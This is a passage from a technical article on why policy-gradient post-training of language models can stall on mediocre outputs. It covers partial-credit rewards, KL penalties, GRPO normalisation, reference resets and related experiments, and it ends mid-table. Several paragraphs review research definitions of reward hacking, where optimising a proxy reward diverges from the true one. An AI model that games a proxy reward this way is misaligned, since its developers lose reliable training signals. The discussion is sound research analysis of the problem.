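One experiment by Shang and colleagues uses the same rewards and starting probabilities as the example, but gives the best output a feature vector of length 1.5 and the mediocre one a vector of length 1, with an inner product of about 1.06. With the correct reward, the mediocre output's rise now increases the best output's logit too, and the best output gains probability at an initial rate of about 0.0175. Scoring the mediocre output at −1, the error that prevented a stall in the example, slows training here by reducing that rate to about 0.0067. If the features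 are similar enough and the mediocre score is low enough, the policy never gets close to the best reward.

Mistakenly giving a bad output a middling score can stall training, but it can also help the policy find the best output if the two outputs are similar.

### Judging a proxy by its distance from the truth

Older theories of reward error compare two reward functions and leave out the path that training takes. One approach, *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023), standardises both functions to remove differences that don't affect how they rank policies, then measures the distance between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the two functions rank policies almost identically when the distance is near 0 and in almost opposite order when it is near 1. The distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below,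 where regret is the ground truth reward lost by optimising the proxy.

That is useful for ruling out disasters, but it can't distinguish the helpful error from the harmful one that results from swapping the proxy and true rewards, because the distance between two reward functions is the same in both directions. Average error doesn't reliably distinguish helpful errors from harmful ones either. On the initial policy's outputs, the helpful error has a mean squared error of 1.62, while the error that leads to hacking has one of only 0.73.

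A small average error also leaves room for a large one on an output that is rare in the data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and others warn that a learned reward can fit its training data well and still lead to high regret. Their result is about where optimisation could end up, but a stall can also delay the policy for a long time on the way there, even when the proxy's best output is the right one.

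*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. Accounting for the policy is a step in the right direction, but a proxy's correlation with the true reward on the starting policy can still be misleading. In the example, the proxy that leads to hacking has a correlation of 0.61 with the true reward, while the helpful proxy has a correlation of only 0.25.

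### Judging a proxy by the order of policies

Another approach is to check whether the proxy ranks policies correctly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

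By this standard, the helpful proxy is hackable. It gives a higher score to a policy that produces the best output 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise (−0.8) than to one that always produces the mediocre output (−1). Under the true reward, the first policy scores −0.8 and the second scores 0.8. Yet training on this proxy finds the best output thousands of times sooner than training on the true reward.

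The definition makes no assumption about the route optimisation takes, because nobody can predict that route reliably. The paper acknowledges that this is arguably too strict, and suggests that later work weight each misranking by how likely training is to encounter it. Attraction to mediocre outputs is a good reason to do so, though that likelihood depends on the starting policy and the algorithm as well as on the two rewards.

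Preserving the order doesn't guarantee fast training either, because the logit speeds also depend on how much better one output is than another. Suppose that the likely output's true reward is −0.9, just above the −1 of the bad ones, and the proxy gives it 0.8. Both functions rank all five outputs the same way, so the proxy's ranking accuracy is perfect. But the best output's probability initially rises at a rate of 0.0055 under the true reward and falls at a rate of 0.00425 under the proxy.

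Dividing all rewards by ten preserves the ranking of all stochastic policies, but with exact, unnormalised gradients it makes any stall ten times longer.

The classic order-preserving change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough measure of how promising the state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This doesn't change which policy is best, and a good potential can greatly shorten learning. When a complete answer counts as a single action, shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt. The constant cancels out of the advantages, so shaping can't cause or fix a stall.

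In tasks with many steps, shaping affects the course of learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping amounts to changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tests this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential, which should be ideal guidance. With initial estimates of 0, the learner soon found a short route, but with estimates of −1 or 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the estimates start too low, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones, and the learner keeps repeating it.

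This resembles attraction to mediocre outputs, but the experiment used Q-learning, which learns the values of actions instead of following a policy gradient. The result supports the general point that two rewards with the same best policy can lead to very different training times, but it provides little evidence about how long a language model would stall.

### Can anyone use this in advance?

One objection to underrating mediocre outputs on purpose is that nobody knows beforehand which outputs are mediocre. A designer would need to know an output's true reward, that a better output exists, and that the two don't share too many features. Someone who knew all that could often just train the model on the better output. Shang and colleagues accept part of this objection, acknowledging that without the ground truth reward, one can't always tell whether a misranking does harm.

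Some of the conditions can be measured, though. Sampling from the initial policy gives an estimate of its average proxy reward, and the probability of any given output can be computed from the model. These two quantities are enough to flag errors that probably don't matter, and the paper bases its harm-aware accuracy measures for reward models on this. In tasks with explicit requirements, the designer also knows which outputs are only partly correct, because the scoring rule defines them. The designer then has to decide whether to give partial credit, and a few hundred samples would show how often the model already meets each requirement.

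Deliberately underrating the mediocre output makes sense only when there is evidence that the model sometimes produces something better. If the best output in the example had no chance of appearing, and the bad ones had its 5% instead, training with the correct reward would still raise the policy's average reward from −0.1 to nearly 0.8. But if the mediocre output were scored −1, every possible output would get the same score and the policy would learn nothing.

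## What KL penalties, sampling and normalisation do to the effect

The theory of stalling describes a policy that follows the exact gradient of the expected reward alone. Real training estimates that gradient from a few sampled outputs, often rescales and clips it, and sometimes adds a KL penalty. Some of these features shorten a stall and others lengthen it. A strong enough penalty can also change the objective so that the optimal policy mostly produces the mediocre answer.

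### When the penalty makes a mediocre answer optimal

With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the reference policy. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

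The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π* itself. Dividing π*(best) by π*(mediocre) removes Z:

π*(best) / π*(mediocre) = [π_ref(best) / π_ref(mediocre)] · exp(Δ/β)

where Δ is the gap between the two rewards.

In the running example, the best output starts with probability 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.50, so the reference ratio of best to mediocre is 0.1. The reward gap is 0.2. At the optimum, the mediocre output is more likely than the best one whenever β exceeds 0.2 / ln 10, or about 0.087. At β = 0.05 the optimal ratio is 5.5, which gives the best output about 85% of the probability. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 0.74, and the mediocre output has 58%.

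This mechanism differs from the stall. A stalled policy is still moving toward the best output, however slowly, but more training won't help a policy that has reached π*. Both can happen even when all the rewards are correct.

The formula also holds for groups of answers that share a reward, with their reference probabilities added up. In the verb-and-alphabet task, full compliance started at 1% and verb-only responses at 60%, so giving verb-only responses half marks puts the threshold at 0.5 / ln 60, or about 0.12. If only one response in a million complied fully, the threshold would still be about 0.038, because it depends on the rarity of full compliance only logarithmically.

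GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested the formula in a small simulation. Two groups of answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference policy favoured the first. By the formula, the preference should switch to the second group when β falls below about 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used strength, and at that value, with rewards between 0 and 1, this mechanism would hardly ever matter. But the effect depends on the size of β relative to the reward gap, so a β that is harmless on one reward scale can be too strong on another.

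Reversing the direction of the KL divergence moves the threshold without removing it. The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the policy's own outputs, while the *forward* KL averages over the reference policy's outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward version has the optimum

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the number Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, this optimum favours the mediocre output when β exceeds about 0.21. It is also more lenient towards bad outputs, which keep almost 5% of the probability at that point. Some implementations of GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident, so it isn't always obvious which formula applies to a given run.

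### Why a weak penalty doesn't protect variety

A weak KL penalty prevents a mediocre optimum but makes the optimum very sensitive to small differences in reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This is desirable if the lower-scoring answer is mediocre, but if the difference is just noise in the reward model, the optimum discards a good answer.

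When two answers earn exactly the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same at the optimum as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays as unusual, relative to the common one, as it was at the start.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, giving both the same reward. Across a range of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The logit rule may explain the collapse. While the model still gives some invalid answers, both 1 and 2 have the same positive advantage, but the likelier answer's logit rises more, so its lead grows.

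Researchers disagree about what causes these collapses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes them to the "mode-seeking" behaviour of the reverse KL, its tendency to settle on one good solution, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing it with other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this description applies to distributions too simple to fit the target. They say a language model is flexible enough to fit a target with several peaks, so the target should be examined first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

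*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. This is true, but the probability can still be so small, for example 10⁻⁴³, that the answer will never be sampled in practice.

### How the penalty changes the wait

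The optimum describes where training ends, but the penalty also affects the route. It changes the logit rule to

dℓ(y)/dt = π(y)[f(y) − average f], where f(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

So the penalty acts like an adjustment to each output's reward, raising it for outputs that have become rarer than under the reference policy. At the start, the two policies are usually identical, so every logarithm is zero and the penalty has no effect. In the running example, the best output therefore begins to lose probability at a rate of 0.00425, whatever the value of β.

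The KL penalty gives the best output a bonus only once its probability π(y) has fallen below its reference value. The bonus grows with the logarithm of the factor by which π(y) has fallen, but the update is scaled by π(y) itself. An output at a hundredth of its reference probability therefore gets a bonus of about 4.6β, applied at a hundredth of the speed.

With only the best and the mediocre output left, the two-output equation becomes

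dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² [Δ + β ln(ρ(1 − p)/p)]

where p is the best output's probability and ρ is the reference ratio. The table shows what this means for a policy that has already stalled, with p = 0.0001, Δ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1.

| β | Time for the best output to reach 10% | Best output's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 19,300 | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10,200 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 6,500 | 42% |
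| 0.2 | 3,700 | 21% |

A stronger penalty makes the policy start moving sooner but also stop earlier. In this example, β = 0.05 looks like a reasonable compromise, but it still leaves a wait of about 10,000 units, and choosing it requires knowing the gap and the ratio.

### Losing the best answer from a good start

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a strong base model can still have this problem, even if it already gives the best answer fairly often. The paper measures a policy's *coverage* by 1/π(best), averaged over prompts, which is the expected number of samples needed to see a best answer. Lower values are better.

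Their theorem constructs a bandit with one prompt and a base model whose coverage is at most 6, so at least one answer in six is optimal. REINFORCE then follows the exact gradient, with a separate logit for each answer and any fixed KL penalty or none. The expected reward rises steadily, but before the policy gets permanently within ε of the best reward, coverage worsens to

exp(c/√ε)

for some positive constant c, and the number of updates needed is at least on the order of that figure divided by α√ε, where α is the learning rate. Quartering the permitted shortfall ε doubles the exponent. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

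This result goes further than the older lower bound for the softmax gravity well, which was mild if the best action started with a decent probability. The newer result is still a worst case, though. In the running example, a best output that started with probability 0.15 took the lead after about 140 units of time, so a decent starting probability often helps.

A fixed KL penalty fails here. It must be at most on the order of ε, because a stronger penalty would make the optimum fall short of the best reward. But a penalty that weak has no significant effect until the best answer has already become exponentially rare. Drawing a few answers from the base model and keeping the highest-scoring one would solve the same task almost at once.

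The proposed remedy is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset its reference to the latest policy. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, it multiplies every output's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises, so t rounds give the same result as a single penalty of strength β/t. With β = 0.2 in the running example, the ratio of best to mediocre rises from 0.1 to 0.27 after one round, 0.74 after two, 2.0 after three and about 15 after five. The best output never loses probability in any round, since no other output has a larger multiplier. The shortfall after t rounds is at most β log(C)/t, where C is the base model's coverage.

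Real runs don't solve each round exactly, but Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the errors are small. The final policy has close to the same rate, and every policy along the way gives best answers at least half as often as the base model, for most prompts. The errors must be smaller when the base model's coverage is worse or when there are more rounds. For policies that are linear in fixed features, they also prove that a simplified PPO with resets needs a number of gradient steps that grows as 1/ε³, whereas REINFORCE needs exponentially many on the hard bandit. In a run with exact gradients on a modified version of that bandit, resetting every 100 steps avoided the long plateau.

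Several training recipes already do something similar. The DeepSeek procedures and ProRL, a method for long training runs, reset the reference periodically, and the algorithms behind Kimi K1.5 and K2 do so implicitly by comparing each new policy with the previous one. But many others take only one to four gradient steps per batch and drop the penalty, or use it to keep the policy close to the original model. The theory suggests that these recipes lose some protection, but how much is unclear because the proofs treat an answer as a single unit and cover only the simplified policies.

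### Answers that never turn up

In practice an output contributes to an update only if the model samples it, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that every output contributes to every update. An output with a probability of 0.001 appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 samples and in 9.2% of groups of 96. In the other groups, the update does not directly raise or lower its probability, however large its advantage.

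Sampling doesn't by itself bias the update, because RLOO's gradient estimate is correct on average. The rare, better answer gets occasional large pushes instead of the steady small ones the exact gradient would give it, but the expected total is the same. Larger groups make those pushes more regular, though the model still produces the answer only about once in 1,000 samples. If its probability has dropped to one in a million, a run of ordinary length may never sample it, in which case the updates never directly reinforce it.

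Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a setting where each prompt has one correct answer, N tokens long with k possible tokens at each position, and only that answer earns a reward. They show that if the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can make it nearly certain with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α. A model that does no better than random guessing has α = k⁻ᴺ, so the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

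The number of reward checks needed to reach a given average error over many prompts depends on the *likelihood quantile*. For an error below 5%, for instance, this is the 5th percentile, across prompts, of the probability that the base model gives the correct answer. If that probability is exponentially small, exponentially many reward checks may be needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a matching lower bound for every learning method that uses the base model and a final-answer reward, so a better optimiser can't remove the barrier in the worst case.

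They also estimated this quantity for Qwen3-8B and its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model did better over most of the range, but on the hardest problems both had an estimated quantile of zero. This fits the theory, though an estimate from a limited number of samples can't distinguish zero from a very small value.

Every answer except the correct one scores 0 in this setting, so there is no mediocre answer to attract the policy, and the difficulty is finding the correct one. A mediocre output makes this search harder because the best answer may be reasonably common at first and then become rare during training, as in coverage collapse. The base model's success rate can therefore overestimate how often the best answer will appear in later batches.

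With a *process reward*, which checks every token as the model writes it, the work needed in the worst case grows with N times k instead of k to the power N. For an answer of 10 tokens with 100 choices each, that is 1,000 instead of 10²⁰, leaving out other factors. A process reward is a kind of partial credit, which also creates mediocre outputs. The two results are compatible because the algorithm with process rewards can continue from a correct beginning to the next token. A finished response that meets only the easy requirement may not help the search reach one that meets every requirement.

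### Baselines and group normalisation

Subtracting the same number, called a *baseline*, from every reward leaves the exact gradient unchanged but changes the sampled updates. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each update reinforces every answer in the batch, including the mediocre ones, and only averaging over many batches corrects this. RLOO uses the mean reward of the other samples as its baseline, so it compares answers within each batch.

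In a group of eight answers to one prompt, with one best output (reward 1) and seven mediocre ones (0.8), RLOO gives the best output an advantage of 0.2 and each mediocre one about −0.03. If the group instead contained one mediocre output and seven bad ones (−1), the mediocre output's advantage would be 1.8. RLOO thus preserves the differences between rewards, so a mediocre output among bad ones gets nine times the advantage of the best output among mediocre ones.

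GRPO divides each output's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. If one output in a group of k scores higher than the rest and the rest score equally, its scaled advantage is √(k − 1), however small the difference in reward. In a group of eight, a single best output among seven mediocre ones therefore gets the same scaled advantage, √7 or about 2.65, as a single mediocre output among seven bad ones. If all the outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. When 99.9% of outputs are mediocre, this happens in about 98% of groups of 16.

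Near a mediocre corner, normalisation helps the best output. Suppose hardly any group contains more than one unusual output. Without normalisation, a best output raises its own logit and lowers the mediocre one in proportion to 0.2, while a bad output raises the mediocre logit in proportion to 1.8. The best output's logit therefore gains on the mediocre one only when the best output is more than 1.8 / (2 × 0.2) = 4.5 times as likely as all the bad outputs together, the same condition as in the three-action bandit. Normalisation makes the two factors equal, which lowers the required ratio to one half.

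Normalisation also reduces the time training takes to learn a rare best output. In groups of 16, such an output with a reward gap of 0.2 gets an expected push about 19 times as large as under the unnormalised gradient. Some of that increase is equivalent to a higher learning rate, which could be set without normalisation. The push is also still proportional to the output's probability, so an output that is ten times rarer still takes about ten times as long to learn.

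Normalisation barely changes how the policy reaches the corner. At the start of the running example, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.91. With large groups, dividing by it makes the policy move roughly 10% faster in the same direction, so the best output still becomes less likely relative to the mediocre one. Normalisation can also give a small reward error as much weight as a real improvement. A padded answer that a reward model scores at 0.81 instead of 0.80 gets the same advantage, √(k − 1), as a much better answer would.

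### Drift without any signal

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch, and they clip the ratio between an output's new and old probability, typically for each token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.0012, or from 0.5 to 0.6. The likely token can therefore gain 500 times as much probability as the unlikely one. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes the researchers who introduced Clip-Higher, a variant with a higher upper limit, as saying that the ordinary limit holds back unlikely "exploration" tokens.

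A rare best answer is probably held back less by this limit than by how seldom it is sampled. If a token appeared in every batch and its probability rose 20% each time, it could go from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 35 batches, but waiting for it to appear usually takes far longer.

Clipping also makes the update differ from the true gradient, and Oertell, Zhan and colleagues devised a test for such deviations. They gave Qwen2.5 Math 7B random rewards on the MATH dataset. No answer earns a higher reward on average, so the true policy gradient is zero in expectation and accuracy should stay flat. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, an algorithm that fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

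Oertell and colleagues found that, in a bandit with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. *Spurious Rewards* similarly attributes the finding that random rewards can improve Qwen's mathematics scores to GRPO amplifying the model's existing habit of writing solutions in the style of Python code, which happened to correlate with correct answers. The improvements may also be misleading because, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* finds, Qwen2.5 had probably seen some of the benchmark problems in training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady gains.

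If the most likely answer is mediocre, this kind of drift adds to its attraction, and better rewards wouldn't remove the drift. It may matter most on a plateau, where the true gradient is weakest. This last point is an inference, because the random-reward runs had no mediocre answer to settle on. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of clipping and normalisation, because GRPO uses both. An easy precaution is to take only one gradient step on each batch of fresh samples. The probability ratio is then still 1, so clipping has no effect.

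### Changing the update rule

An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/β), so no single mediocre output can be likelier than the best one. But there are usually many more ways to write a mediocre answer than a perfect one. If there are a million mediocre answers for each best one and their rewards differ by 0.2, the policy is still more likely to give a mediocre answer unless β is below about 0.014. Mei and Osband note that the bonus speeds up convergence but biases the optimum.

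The *natural policy gradient* addresses the cause of the delay by correcting each step for how strongly a change in the parameters affects the probabilities. For a tabular policy, this cancels the factor π(y), so each logit changes at a rate equal to its advantage. The ratio of the best output's probability to the mediocre one's then grows like exp(Δt). With a starting probability of 0.0001 and a gap of Δ = 0.2, the best output becomes as likely as the mediocre one after about 46 units of time instead of about 25,000, and its probability never falls. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the method reaches the global optimum at a rate that doesn't depend on how badly the starting distribution matches the optimal policy's.

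Cancelling π(y) requires estimating the advantage of outputs that the model almost never produces. Exact gradients already include this information, but when training uses samples, each rare output has to be weighted heavily when it appears, which makes the updates noisy. In a large network, the correction is also only approximate. The reference resets of Huang and colleagues aim at the same sequence of policies and are more practical.

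In their paper on the gravity well, Mei and colleagues proposed the *escort transform*, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a power of each parameter's absolute value. This weakens the link between an output's probability and how fast training changes that probability. However, language models are pretrained with a softmax, so one couldn't simply switch to the escort transform at the start of reinforcement learning.

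Mei and Osband keep the softmax and change the weights of the update instead. Their *delightful* policy gradient multiplies each output's term by

w(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(A(y) log π(y) / η))

where η is a temperature. The weight is close to 1 for a rare output with a large positive advantage and close to 0 for a rare output with a large negative one. At η = 1, a bad output with an advantage of −1 keeps about 13% of its weight if its probability is 0.15. With a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of −1.8, it keeps about four millionths. As η approaches zero, only outputs with positive advantages count.

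Ignoring the bad outputs removes the self-trapping that they cause. In the earlier corner example, where the mediocre output had 99.8% of the probability, the best output's logit still rises at about 0.0002 in the zero-temperature limit, but the mediocre output's logit now falls at about the same rate instead of rising.

For that limit, Mei and Osband prove that the time until the best of K outputs either draws level with the mediocre one or leaves a region near the corner is at most

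(4K / (Δ · ε₀)) · log(π₀(mediocre) / π₀(best))

where ε₀ is the initial probability of everything except the mediocre output. They describe this escape bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio. It also contains 1/ε₀, though, and the proof applies only where the best output has at least a 1/K share of ε₀. So if the best output gets ten times rarer, ε₀ must eventually shrink too, and the bound grows about tenfold. What the method removes is the extra trap set by the bad outputs. The slow start of a rare output remains, much as in the case with only two outputs. Far from a corner, even the trap can persist: at the start of the running example, the best output still loses probability in the zero-temperature limit, at a rate of 0.0016 instead of 0.0043.

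The experiments are consistent with this more modest reading. On three-action bandits with a poor start, the delightful gradient's escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ, while ordinary policy gradient's grew faster. In a second test, Mei and Osband trained a small network to give the same wrong digit for every handwritten image, for up to 10,000 steps, then retrained it with rewards for correct answers. After 10,000 steps of retraining, the delightful gradient's error was about the same however long the bad training had lasted, while ordinary policy gradient did worse after longer bad training.

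The paper's own counterexample shows how the method can fail when different states share parameters. An agent lands in one of two states with equal probability. One action earns 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and doing nothing earns 0 in both. A single parameter sets the probability p of taking the action in either state. Ordinary policy gradient correctly drives p to 0. The zero-temperature version gives the −100 less weight because its advantage is negative, and settles at p = 1/11, where the agent loses about 4 per attempt on average. At η = 1, the method gets stuck near p = 0.116.

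A language model shares nearly all its parameters across prompts, and some habits, such as guessing confidently, may raise reward slightly on many prompts but lower it a lot on a few. The digit test suggests that the failure isn't inevitable in a network, but the rewards in that test didn't conflict in this way.

Two remedies for lost variety also keep answers with less than the highest reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, adjusts the rewards of all answers that score above a threshold so that they are equally likely at the optimum. In the task with answers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both in nearly equal numbers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

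MARA and inverse probability scaling both work as intended among answers of similar quality, but they can also benefit a mediocre answer. If MARA's threshold in the running example is 0.7, the mediocre output qualifies as good enough and gets the same share as the best one. At β = 0.05, this cuts the best output's share from 85% to 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, MARA would leave the example unchanged, because only one output qualifies and its reward needs no adjustment. Inverse probability scaling, applied to just the best and the mediocre output, would leave the mediocre one with 44%.

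## Experiments with partial credit and fallback answers

The theory mostly covers tabular policies and exact gradients, so the stall might not occur in language models. The most direct tests give a language model an intermediate reward for a mediocre answer and compare the results with those from another reward scheme or training method.

### Half a mark for each constraint

Shang and colleagues took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a set of general chatbot requests, and added the same two constraints to each. The constraints came from IFBench, a benchmark that uses constraints a program can check. One reward scheme gave 0.5 for each constraint a response met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. They trained the models with GRPO for 1,000 steps, without a KL penalty. Each step used 16 prompts, and each prompt got 96 responses from Qwen3-1.7B, 64 from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct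 or 32 from OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

For each model, the main results cover one pair of constraints with very different initial success rates and one pair with similar rates.

| Model | Easy constraint with a hard one | Constraints with similar success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Include exactly 13 numbers; put each word on a new line |
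| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Use at least 5 pronouns; begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | Start with a verb; use at least 5 pronouns |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | Use at least 5 pronouns; make each sentence exactly 5 words longer than the one before | Nest quotes at least three levels deep; use no word more than 10 times |

With the uneven pairs, all three models learned only the easier constraint under partial credit, but could learn both constraints under the all-or-nothing reward. With the similar pairs, both schemes tended to work well.

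The logit rule predicts this pattern. In the invented example from the start of this article, 39% of responses meet neither constraint, 60% meet only the verb constraint, and 1% meet both. If each kind of response counts as a single output, the probability of full compliance initially falls by 0.00014 per unit of time under partial credit and rises by 0.00015 under the all-or-nothing reward. Full compliance becomes the most likely kind of response after about 800 units of time under partial credit, compared with about 70 under the all-or-nothing reward.

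More generally, let m be the mark for a partly correct response and V the average reward. The logit of full compliance rises faster than that of the partly correct response if

π(full) / π(partial) > (m − V) / (1 − V)

In the uneven example, the left side is 0.017 and the right side is 0.28, so full compliance falls behind. Suppose instead that a model meets each of two constraints 30% of the time, independently. It meets both 9% of the time and each one without the other 21% of the time. The left side is now 0.43 and the right side is 0.29, so full compliance pulls ahead even with partial credit.

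In the main uneven setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught Qwen both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on whether fully correct responses turned up often enough during training. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly reproducible. Someone who can do only one run must therefore choose between reliably teaching the model one constraint and having a roughly even chance of teaching it both. Three independent runs would give about a 7 in 8 chance of at least one success.

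Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of constraints for each model and reported those that showed "representative behaviors". The results show that the stall can happen in three small models, but not how often it would happen with a randomly chosen pair. They stopped the runs after 1,000 steps because success rates tended to level off by then, so the models might still have escaped the stall with more training.

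### Uneven constraints that a model can still learn

Two further pairs of constraints show that an uneven start isn't enough to cause a stall. In one, Qwen had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list, and it learned both constraints quickly under either reward. In the other, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. Here partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, which Shang and colleagues say often happens when the initial chance of meeting both constraints is near zero.

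A simple model helps to explain these exceptions. Suppose that the policy can adjust the two constraints separately, meeting the easy one with probability a and the hard one, independently, with probability b. The expected reward is (a + b)/2 with partial credit and ab with the all-or-nothing reward. The logit for meeting the hard constraint then moves at these speeds:

- partial credit: b(1 − b)/2
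- all-or-nothing: ab(1 − b)

Under partial credit, the speed at which the model learns the hard constraint doesn't depend on a, the success rate on the easy constraint, so success on the easy one can't slow that learning. The model learns the hard constraint faster under the all-or-nothing reward when a is above one half. If a is only 0.01, it learns 50 times more slowly than under partial credit, because most responses that meet the hard constraint fail the easy one and earn nothing.

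Real models probably fall between this case and the tabular policy. GRPO applies a response's advantage to all its tokens, so rewarding an ordinary paragraph for its opening verb also reinforces the rest of the paragraph, which breaks the alphabet rule. An opening verb conflicts much less with a list of multiples of 7. This explanation is an inference from the constraints, and the experiments did not test it.

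### Partial credit first, full marks later

A model can learn from the all-or-nothing reward only if it sometimes succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it never does. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text format for the factories so that no model could have seen solutions in it. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

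The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 of them, with three reward schedules:

- With a reward only for passing every test, training made no progress.
- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
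- With the share of tests passed first and the strict reward afterwards, the rate of full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed steeply. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

The plateau under partial credit looks like attraction to mediocre outputs. The programs stopped improving while earning only some of the marks, and the later success shows that the same model could learn to write better ones. But partial credit must also have made full solutions more likely, or the strict reward would have failed after the switch as it did from the start. Even a tiny increase could be enough, because each step produced 768 programs. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the strict reward would have a full solution to reinforce about every 13 steps.

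The 450 flat steps after the switch have a different cause, the rarity of full solutions. A program that passes only some of the tests now earns 0, so it no longer attracts the policy. The logit rule predicts a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, because the probability of a rare best output grows at a rate proportional to its square. With two outputs, if the better one starts at a probability of one in 10,000, about 99% of the time it takes to reach one half passes before it reaches 1%. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", and they saw it again with Nemotron-14B on the same puzzles and with Qwen on programs that simulate bouncing balls.

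Partial credit didn't always lead to full solutions. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, but the rate of full passes stayed at zero. Training on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were related. After basic puzzles, training on REGEX, which also involves matching patterns, led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but training on a similarly difficult family about comparing numbers did not. This suggests that a partly correct program helps when its method carries over to the full solution. Similarly, a mediocre output can help training rather than hinder it when its feature vector is similar to that of a better output.

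A short warm-up with partial credit can help even when the model already succeeds sometimes. On REGEX, where the initial success rate was small but above zero, training with partial credit for 100 steps and then switching to the strict reward gave faster and steadier progress than the strict reward alone. This doesn't contradict the IFBench result, because that experiment used partial credit for the whole run.

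The table puts the two sets of experiments together.

| Task | Full success at the start | Partial credit throughout | All-or-nothing throughout | Partial credit, then all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
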